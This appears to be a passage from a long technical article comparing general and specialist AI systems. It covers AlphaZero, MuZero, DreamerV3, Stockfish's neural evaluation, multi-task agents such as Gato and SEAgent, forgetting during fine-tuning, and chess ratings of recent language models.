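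DeepMind reported a longer match in 2018 under conditions closer to a tournament's. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, for a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of opening moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero also won a series in which it had less thinking time than Stockfish.

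The rematch resolved the complaints about time and software versions, but it did not fully resolve the one about hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, and there is no exact way to equate the two kinds of chip. Even so, a general learning method had at least matched the best handwritten chess program. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

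### MuZero

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game, because its search used them to work out which position would follow each move. That is impossible for a task whose rules nobody has written down. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with MuZero, a program that learns its own model of what happens after each action and searches within that model.

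The first part of MuZero's network converts an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts good moves and the likely outcome from each hidden state. Training compares these predictions with real play over sequences of five actions. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect good play.

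MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, where programs that planned ahead had done badly. Researchers usually score these games so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program, R2D2, which it beat on 42 of the 57 games.

MuZero reached these scores after training on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a version that reused old experience and trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of data.

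### DreamerV3

A learning method can in principle apply to many tasks and still need an expert to adjust its settings for each one. One reason is that the size of rewards varies. One game might award a single point for winning, while another awards thousands of points for each action, and settings that suit one can make learning fail on the other. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which was designed to work across tasks with one fixed configuration.

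DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model differently from MuZero. During training, it generates imagined sequences of 16 steps and learns from them which actions lead to high rewards. When it acts in the real environment, it chooses an action directly, without a search. To handle rewards of different sizes, it compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

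This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 100,000 into 11.5, so the network never has to predict very large numbers. DreamerV3 also rescales total rewards so that the same exploration setting works across tasks.

Hafner and colleagues tested this configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. They compared it with the best published methods, many of which experts had tuned for the specific benchmark. With 200 million frames per Atari game, DreamerV3 outscored MuZero while using a fraction of the computing power. On 16 games with randomly generated levels, it only matched the tuned specialist method. On a test that allows just two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero scored higher than DreamerV3, though restarting levels early gave it some advantage.

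DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier lessons. To reach a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in sequence, in a world that is different every time. Every agent the team trained on Minecraft collected a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier system, VPT, used 720 processors for nine days as well as recordings of human play. The task was slightly easier for DreamerV3 than for a person because the team simplified block breaking.

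The next version, Dreamer 4, learns the diamond task from a fixed set of recorded play, without practising in the game itself (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). This matters for robots because letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error can be unsafe.

### A separate network for every game

MuZero and DreamerV3, like AlphaZero, produce a new specialist with each training run. Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV3 agent for each task, and they list a single model that covers many domains as future work.

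Training from scratch for each new game is quick by human standards if the game runs fast on a computer and thousands of chips are available. It is much less useful when practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, or when a user needs an answer on the first attempt. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 article that highly skilled AI systems often failed on "even slightly modified tasks."

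### Stockfish adopts a neural network

AlphaZero's victory ended the specialist's lead only briefly. On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace the handwritten evaluation, an idea taken from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating it all. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside Stockfish's existing alpha-beta search. In a test of 60,000 games, it raised Stockfish's rating by about 93 Elo points.

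The handwritten evaluation soon became obsolete. By the time Stockfish's developers deleted it in August 2023, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural one, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the handwritten evaluation.

Stockfish also learned directly from AlphaZero's descendants. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, lost to Stockfish by only 50.5 to 49.5 in the TCEC final of February 2019. Its developers reported that it won a later final by 52.5 to 47.5, but Stockfish won again in October 2020, by 54.5 to 45.5.

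The Leela team then supplied billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish's developers combined these with their own data to train version 14's network. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, the release before the one AlphaZero beat. By version 19, released in 2026, the training data had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, and the developers had rescored all of them with a Leela network. They report that the program consistently wins engine championships.

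The strongest chess specialist now depends on a general learning method for its training data. It is still a specialist, because its developers design the network's inputs and the search around chess. Version 19, for example, gained strength partly from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns. AlphaZero's 2018 result showed that a general method could overtake a handwritten program, but it is little evidence of how a general method compares with a specialist trained on data that such a method produced.

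### Student of Games

Chess and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players can see everything about the position. AlphaZero's search doesn't work reliably in poker, where each player has hidden cards. The value of a move in poker depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A bet with a strong hand, for example, earns less if the opponent knows the player never bluffs. Good players must also vary their choices. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock will lose to paper.

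*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) introduced one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network, search and self-play. But its network also receives the probabilities of each player's possible hidden information, such as the cards they might hold. Its search uses counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. The search then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. Repeating this moves the average strategy towards one that no opponent can exploit.

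Schmid and colleagues proved that the search in Student of Games approaches perfect play as computation increases, provided that the network's estimates are accurate enough. AlphaZero's search has no such guarantee for games with hidden information. To measure any playing strength lost by covering more kinds of games, Schmid and colleagues trained AlphaZero and Student of Games with similar amounts of hardware and entered both in tournaments. The table uses the ratings in *Student of Games* and adds the expected score per game, calculated from each rating gap. Ratings for chess and Go are on separate scales.

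| Game | Simulations per move | AlphaZero's rating | Student of Games' rating | Gap | Expected score for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8,000 | 455 | 268 | 187 | 0.25 |
| Chess | 60,000 | 592 | 420 | 172 | 0.27 |
| Go | 8,000 | 2,875 | 1,902 | 973 | 0.004 |
| Go | 16,000 | 3,139 | 1,970 | 1,169 | 0.001 |

In chess, Student of Games (SoG) was clearly weaker but still competitive. It rated 38 points above Stockfish 8 when Stockfish had four threads and one second per move, but 110 points below it when Stockfish had 16 threads and four seconds. In Go, SoG won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, even with twice as many simulations per move. Schmid and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient in games without hidden information, and they call the difference "the price of SoG's generality." The true gap may be larger than the table indicates, because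 the time SoG needs grows faster than the number of simulations.

The results for games with hidden information were better. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). More specialized poker programs had beaten Slumbot by larger margins, including 176 thousandths for Supremus, but those figures come from separate experiments. In the board game Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a player who is usually invisible, Student of Games won 55% of its games against the best specialist program, using 400 simulations per search while the specialist used 10 million.

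The broader method was therefore more than 1,000 Elo points weaker than the specialist program in Go, but stronger than the specialist in Scotland Yard. One likely reason is that the specialists differed in quality. Researchers had worked on Go programs for decades, and AlphaZero was among the strongest ever built, whereas few people had tried to build a strong Scotland Yard program.

More recent work has extended general methods to games with far more hidden information. Student of Games has to list every possibility consistent with what both players can see, which is feasible for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em but impossible for Stratego, a board game in which the opponent's pieces can have more than 10^33 arrangements. In *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate likely arrangements instead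 of listing them all. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The same techniques produced record results in three other games, again with separate training for each.

### The bitter lesson and the case for focus

These programs are some of the best evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson that computing power tends to beat human expertise. Deep Blue's team wrote thousands of evaluation features by hand. AlphaZero, which had no handwritten features, beat a program of the same kind as Deep Blue. Stockfish's developers eventually deleted their own handwritten evaluation because a trained network was better.

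That summary overstates the lesson. Stockfish's developers still make the engine stronger by choosing inputs based on their knowledge of chess, and AlphaZero needed a game with exact rules and no hidden information. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly cite AlphaZero as a general method that succeeded by exploiting structure common to a family of tasks.

AlphaZero also illustrates the distinction between needing less knowledge of a domain and gaining nothing by specializing in it. Its designers needed almost no knowledge of chess, but they devoted an entire network and training run to the game. Someone can therefore accept Sutton's argument about handwritten knowledge and still expect a network that trains only on chess to beat one that also trains on Go at chess.

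Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, offers a small piece of evidence for this view. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the game, and Sokota and colleagues used one network to arrange the pieces and another to choose moves. They kept the two separate because a single model would have had to handle "two unrelated tasks," and because the networks learned best with different designs and settings. However, they do not report a comparison with a combined network.

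AlphaZero's results don't show how much a network gains from training on only one game either. Silver and colleagues compared their single-game networks with handwritten programs and with earlier networks that also trained on one game. To measure the gain, they would have had to train another network on chess, shogi and Go together and play it against the three single-game networks.

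## Experiments that train one model for many tasks, or retrain it for one

Several teams, working mostly with video games, robots and office software, have compared broad and narrow training, which the AlphaZero experiments did not do. The best-controlled comparisons keep the learning method the same and vary only the range of tasks. Broad training has often reduced performance somewhat, but the loss shrinks with a larger network, and one team reversed it by training in stages.

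### How training on one task can hurt another

A neural network learns in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Two tasks conflict when a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, u and v. Task A works best at u = 2 and v = 1, while task B works best at u = −1 and v = 1. Each task's loss is the squared distance from its own best setting:

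loss A = (u − 2)² + (v − 1)²

loss B = (u + 1)² + (v − 1)²

If both weights start at zero, loss A is 5 and loss B is 2. The gradient is (−4, −2) for task A and (2, −2) for task B. Subtracting one tenth of A's gradient from the weights gives u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. Loss A falls to 3.2, but loss B rises to 2.6. The increase in v lowers both losses, but the increase in u raises loss B by more than the increase in v lowers it.

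A simple test for such a conflict is to multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add the results. Here that gives (−4 × 2) + (−2 × −2) = −4. A negative total means that a small enough step to improve either task makes the other worse.

Training on both tasks equally ends at u = 0.5 and v = 1, where the loss on each task is 2.25. A model trained on either task alone would reach zero loss on that task, and this gap is an example of negative transfer.

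A third weight solves the problem. If each task has its own u and they share v, both losses can reach zero with three weights, whereas two separate specialists need four. The model only needs a way to identify the current task. Each task also benefits from the other's training data, because every example from A that improves v helps B too. Larger networks have more room to separate tasks, but the weights to share aren't specified in advance, so training has to find a good division.

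### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converts text, images, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens, the small units that language models process. It then predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word.

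Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents that had each learned one environment through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task so that random play got 0% and the specialist got 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 80% on 35 of 45 tasks but above 90% on only three.

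The specialists that supplied the recordings still beat Gato at Atari. Gato reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. On the hardest level of BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, Gato scored 75%, while two earlier systems trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%.

Gato's network was small for so many tasks, at 1.2 billion weights, because Reed and colleagues wanted it to run fast enough to control a robot in real time. The main set of 51 Atari games made up 9.5% of its training examples, or about 0.2% per game. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or reinforcement learning on the recordings instead of pure imitation, might close the gap with the specialists. An agent that only imitates specialists has little chance of surpassing them, so Gato's scores can't show whether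 broad training could produce a better player than narrow training.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) says that Gato did not yet fully benefit from combining so many tasks in one framework. The same network could do all of them, but there was little sign that learning one task made it better at another.

### The Multi-Game Decision Transformer

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether knowledge carries over by training one network on 41 Atari games. Their training data contained 4.1 billion steps of play by earlier agents, from beginner to expert. Imitating all the play equally would have produced a mediocre player, so they trained the network to predict future points as well as actions.

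When the network plays, it first picks a target for its future points and then chooses an action that fits the target. It favours high targets by multiplying the predicted probability of each possible total R by

exp(10 × (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

The totals range from −20 to 100, so adding 12 points to a target multiplies its weight by about 2.7. The network still rarely picks a total to which it assigns a near-zero probability. This method beat plain imitation on 31 of the 41 games.

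The largest version, with 200 million weights, scored 126% on the scale used for MuZero, where 100% is human level. This figure averages the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. The network scored higher than the recorded play it learned from, which reached 101% on the same measure. A version with 40 million weights averaged 95% over five training runs. Adding weights therefore helped a great deal, as the example with the third weight would suggest, although Lee and colleagues trained the largest version only once.

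Agents trained on a single game were still the strongest. The comparison is an imperfect test of breadth because the single-game agents used other learning methods, and some practised in the games instead of learning from recordings.

Lee and colleagues also kept five games out of training to test adaptation: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 1% of the recorded play for each game. The pretrained network did better than one trained from scratch on the same data with a different learning method, called CQL. Pretraining on the other games improved CQL too, so the benefit did not come only from the choice of method. Larger versions of the pretrained network adapted better than smaller ones. This is good evidence that experience with many games helps a network learn a new one faster. However, each fine-tuned copy was a specialist,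 and Lee and colleagues did not report how well it still played the original 41 games.

### Robots and agents built on language models

A 2023 robotics experiment found that training on pooled data helped most where a laboratory had little data of its own. The Open X-Embodiment collaboration combined recordings from many laboratories and trained a small network called RT-1 either on one laboratory's data or on the combined data. In laboratories with little data, the version trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed themselves. Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, that version did worse than the one trained only on the laboratory's own data. A far larger network trained on the combined data made up most or all of the difference.

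Gato learned everything from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) describes a later shift towards agents built on models already trained on text and images. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several agents that use such models both to operate software and to act in physical or simulated spaces. One of them, NaviMaster, treats tapping through a phone app and moving through a building as the same kind of decision problem, and learns both by reinforcement learning.

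Tests of the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) come closest to a direct comparison with specialists. According to *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), one GEA model handles robot manipulation, navigation, video games and software, and it beats or comes close to purpose-built systems on many benchmarks. When a simulated robot had to find and pick up objects in rooms it had never seen, GEA succeeded 83% of the time. It outperformed a specialist trained on the task with reinforcement learning, even though the specialist had access to the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

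GEA's result is a clear improvement on Gato's, but training on many tasks may not be the reason. GEA began with a large model's general knowledge of language and images, which the specialist lacked. To test whether the range of tasks helped, researchers would have to fine-tune the same starting model on the picking task alone and compare it with GEA. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) still described reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the effects of actions as something a generalist agent "should acquire", rather than something current agents have.

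### Training specialists first and merging them

Office software provides a better-controlled comparison. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to operate five programs from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. The programs were the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the presentation program Impress, the media player VLC and the word processor Writer. Every version started from the same seven-billion-weight model, UI-TARS.

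A language model, rather than a human, wrote the training tasks for each program and made them harder as the agent improved. A second model used the agent's screenshots to judge which actions had helped and which had caused a failure. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to repeat the helpful actions and avoid the harmful ones.

Sun and colleagues trained five specialists in this way, one for each program, and also one generalist on all five programs together. They then tried a third approach:

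1. They collected about 3,500 successful attempts from the five specialists.
2. They distilled the specialists into one model by training it to reproduce those attempts.
3. They trained the combined model further, by reinforcement learning on all five programs.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version completed, averaged over three runs.

| Version | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
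|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Five separate specialists | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| One model trained jointly | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| One model after distillation | 30.4 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Distilled model after further training | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| Humans | 73.9 | 73.1 | 80.9 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 74.5 |

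Joint training had a generality cost of 1.6 points by the measure Zhang and colleagues proposed. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted two older reinforcement learning methods, DigiRL and WebRL, to the same starting model. The generality cost was 0.8 points with DigiRL and 2.2 points with WebRL.

The staged approach turned the loss into a gain of 2.3 points, and the final generalist beat the specialist on every program. After distillation alone, the model was worse than both the specialists and the jointly trained model. It overtook them only after more reinforcement learning. Distillation may have helped because an agent learns little from trial and error while it almost always fails. The original model completed only 11% of the tasks, but the distilled one completed 28%, so it had many more successes to learn from.

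The final model beat the specialists by a small margin, completing about three more of the benchmark's 136 tasks for these programs per run than the specialists did together. It had also received more training than any single specialist. Sun and colleagues report that the specialists' gains levelled off after three rounds of training, so extra training alone is less likely to explain the difference, but they did not compare versions with equal total training. They also note that their tasks are fairly simple, taking a human expert fewer than 20 steps.

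DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar approach on a much larger scale. According to its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company trained separate specialists from one pretrained model for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then produced training data for the final general model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

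These results weaken the claim that a shared model must do worse than specialists on the tasks it was trained for. But they don't make specialists unnecessary, because both teams had to train specialists first. The finished model also only has to match specialists built from the same starting model. DeepSeek's mathematics specialist, for example, was a language model, not a program designed around one kind of problem.

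### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3.2 also divides its work internally. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. A small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If the router picks two experts and assigns them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is

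0.7 × (first expert's output) + 0.3 × (second expert's output)

In DeepSeek's design, such a layer uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus a separate one that is always active. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It can therefore store much more than a 37-billion-weight model, with a similar amount of computation per token.

This arrangement can reduce negative transfer. In the earlier example, the router could send task A to an expert with u = 2 and task B to an expert with u = −1, while both tasks used the same v. Training on one task would then leave the other task's expert unchanged.

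Evidence from real models suggests that the experts in such a model work in combination, rather than each handling a subject such as chemistry or French. The router chooses again for every token and in every layer, so a single sentence passes through many combinations of experts. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific articles from other fields used the experts in very similar proportions. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on features such as grammar and punctuation than on the subject. The experts also train together and rely on shared parts of the network, so nobody could remove one and use it as a chemistry program.

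A mixture-of-experts model is a general model in the ordinary sense, since one network with one set of weights performs all the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues exempt systems with a dedicated part for each job from their argument. But if a model's experts divide the work by grammar and other features common to many subjects, unrelated tasks still share resources, and success at all of them would count against the argument. Routing alone does not show whether a model has a dedicated part for each task. To find out, researchers would have to switch off groups of experts and check whether only one task suffers.

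### What a network loses when it learns something new

The usual way to make a general model much better at one task is to fine-tune it on examples of that task. This can make the model lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989.

The two-weight model shows how forgetting happens. Suppose it has learned task A perfectly, with u = 2 and v = 1, and then trains only on task B. The weights move to u = −1 and v = 1, which is perfect for B, but the loss on A rises from 0 to 9 because the new training data has no examples from A to discourage the change. Mixing old examples into the training data reduces forgetting, and so does penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

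A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish between a new pair of image categories. They measured its accuracy on the current pair, so forgetting older pairs did not lower its score. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model.

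Repeatedly resetting a small number of the network's least useful units to random values kept the network from losing its ability to learn over thousands of tasks. The experiment used fairly small networks that learned one narrow task after another, so a large language model might not lose that ability at the same rate. But it does show that a system can adapt quickly at first and then more slowly, which a test with only one new task would miss.

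### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and learns from their scores.

They trained a language model with three billion weights, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. They measured the language model's forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks that covered common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming.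 For the robot model, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

As the model improved on the new task, its performance on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning led to a large drop on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

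KL = Σ p(y) × log₂(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the new model's. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. The table compares two ways of learning to be right 99% of the time.

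| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps its preference for A | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.62 bits |
| Learns from examples that all use B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.95 bits |

Both new models are equally accurate, but the second has changed far more. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because the model can only learn from answers it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning produces the larger change if the person or program that wrote the examples preferred B. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, this form of reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Their proof measures the divergence with p and q swapped.

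To test this explanation in a small experiment, they first trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it only to decide whether a digit was odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, where measurement is noisier, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

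The most convincing result is that supervised fine-tuning can be made to forget less than reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, the network was trained on the set of correct labels calculated to require the smallest change from the original network. It retained more of its earlier ability than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and retaining earlier abilities as reinforcement learning did. How much a model forgets therefore depends on which answers it learns to give.

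Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it trained the model on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of the model's wrong answers. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers caused as little forgetting as the standard version. A method that learned from an outside source's correct and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

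This may help explain why specialist distillation works. SEAgent's specialists all started from UI-TARS and learned by reinforcement, so their successful attempts were probably closer to what UI-TARS would do than human demonstrations would have been. Sun and colleagues did not measure how close they were or test the final model on tasks outside the five programs.

Reinforcement learning can adapt a model only by rewarding what it already does at least occasionally, so a model that never solves a problem gets no signal about how to improve. It may then need outside examples, and training on those carries a greater risk of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had no explanation for why a larger KL divergence on a new task disrupts old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

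### Training a language model on chess

Chess is a useful test of this trade-off because an ordinary small language model plays it badly. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, to play chess and then tested it in other areas. They used supervised fine-tuning, first on conversations about chess and then on selected reasoning from games between language models. They then applied reinforcement learning, with Stockfish grading the model's moves.

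Before training, Qwen3-8B chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 13.4% of the time, even when given a list of legal moves. A program that picked legal moves at random did so 14.8% of the time. After training, the model did so 40.2% of the time. Its rating in the project's own competition rose from 1335 to 1612 after supervised fine-tuning and to 1776 after reinforcement learning. Without the list, 87.6% of its moves were legal after training, up from 9.8%.

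The next table gives its percentage scores on six benchmarks that have nothing to do with chess.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before chess training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 25.2 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 18.6 | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 25.9 | 30.4 | 48.0 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 41.3 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
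| CruxEval | Understanding code | 73.3 | 68.0 | 72.3 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 85.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

The model lost surprisingly little of its earlier ability. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 44.9 to 48.0, but only because of ZebraLogic; without that benchmark, the average fell from 48.7 to 48.0. The 0.7-point gain on AIME, the mathematics benchmark, is too small to mean much, since the test has only 30 problems and 0.7 points is about a fifth of one problem. The final model's score on LiveCodeBench is the same as the original's, although Liu and colleagues also describe that result as an improvement.

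The order in which the scores changed broadly fits the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores in mathematics, code understanding and reading comprehension, and reinforcement learning then recovered some or all of each loss. The exception was BigCodeBench, where the score fell only during reinforcement learning.

After chess training, the model's score on medium-sized ZebraLogic puzzles rose from 12.1% to 55.4%. In these puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Liu and colleagues examined the model's answers and found that after the training it worked through the clues more systematically and checked its solution more often, which may help explain the improvement.

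A further experiment supports a connection with the chess data. When Liu and colleagues gave the original model reinforcement learning in mathematics alone, it scored 28.0% on ZebraLogic. A model that had supervised fine-tuning on chess before the same training scored 42.4%. But the chess-trained model scored the same as the other on LiveCodeBench and lower on the remaining four benchmarks, including CruxEval, where it scored 73.3% against 77.5%.

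Chess itself may not have caused the gain. The supervised examples contained written reasoning from games that larger models also played in, so Qwen3-8B could have learned from these examples to reason more carefully. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the model on equally careful reasoning about another subject, or on chess moves without reasoning.

The trained model also remained weak at chess compared with specialist systems. Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur, was rated 2220 in the same competition, 444 points higher. At that gap, the language model's expected score under the Elo formula is about 0.07 per game.

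## General language models against chess engines

The chess-trained model in the last experiment had only eight billion weights and was far weaker than an engine that imitates a human amateur. Much larger general models now play far better. Chess is the clearest direct contest between such models and specialists because both can play by the same rules, and Stockfish can grade each move far more accurately than a language model or a person could.

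### How a language model plays

Harnesses usually describe the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row. For the starting position, it begins

rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR

Lower-case letters stand for Black's pieces and capitals for White's, and each 8 stands for a row of eight empty squares. The model usually replies with a piece's starting square and its destination, so e2e4 moves the piece on e2 to e4. Wen, Tang and Anderson explain in *ChessQA* (2025) that this format has only one way to write each move, which makes replies easy to check.

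ChessBenchLLM also gives the model a diagram of the board made of text characters and any reasoning it wrote earlier in the game. The harness in *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) instead starts a new conversation for each move, with no record of the game. The model can ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes more than ten turns to choose a move. Neither harness lets the model consult an engine.

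Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games against a program that chooses legal moves at random. Models that write out their reasoning before answering won 45% of these games on average, while other models won 0.7%. The other models lost 72% of their games by making too many invalid replies or never settling on a move. By comparison, Saplin reports that Stockfish beat the random player every time, even with a limit of a tenth of a millisecond per move.

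Some of the stronger models then played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill. The best of them, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale. Later models did much better. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led the project's leaderboard with 1532 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1511, according to Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

### The latest ratings

The next table lists selected ratings from ChessBenchLLM in mid-November 2026. The last column shows the percentage of moves that were legal on the first attempt. Gemini 4 Carbon used its medium reasoning setting, and the other models from 2026 used their high setting.

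| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6 |
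| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9 |

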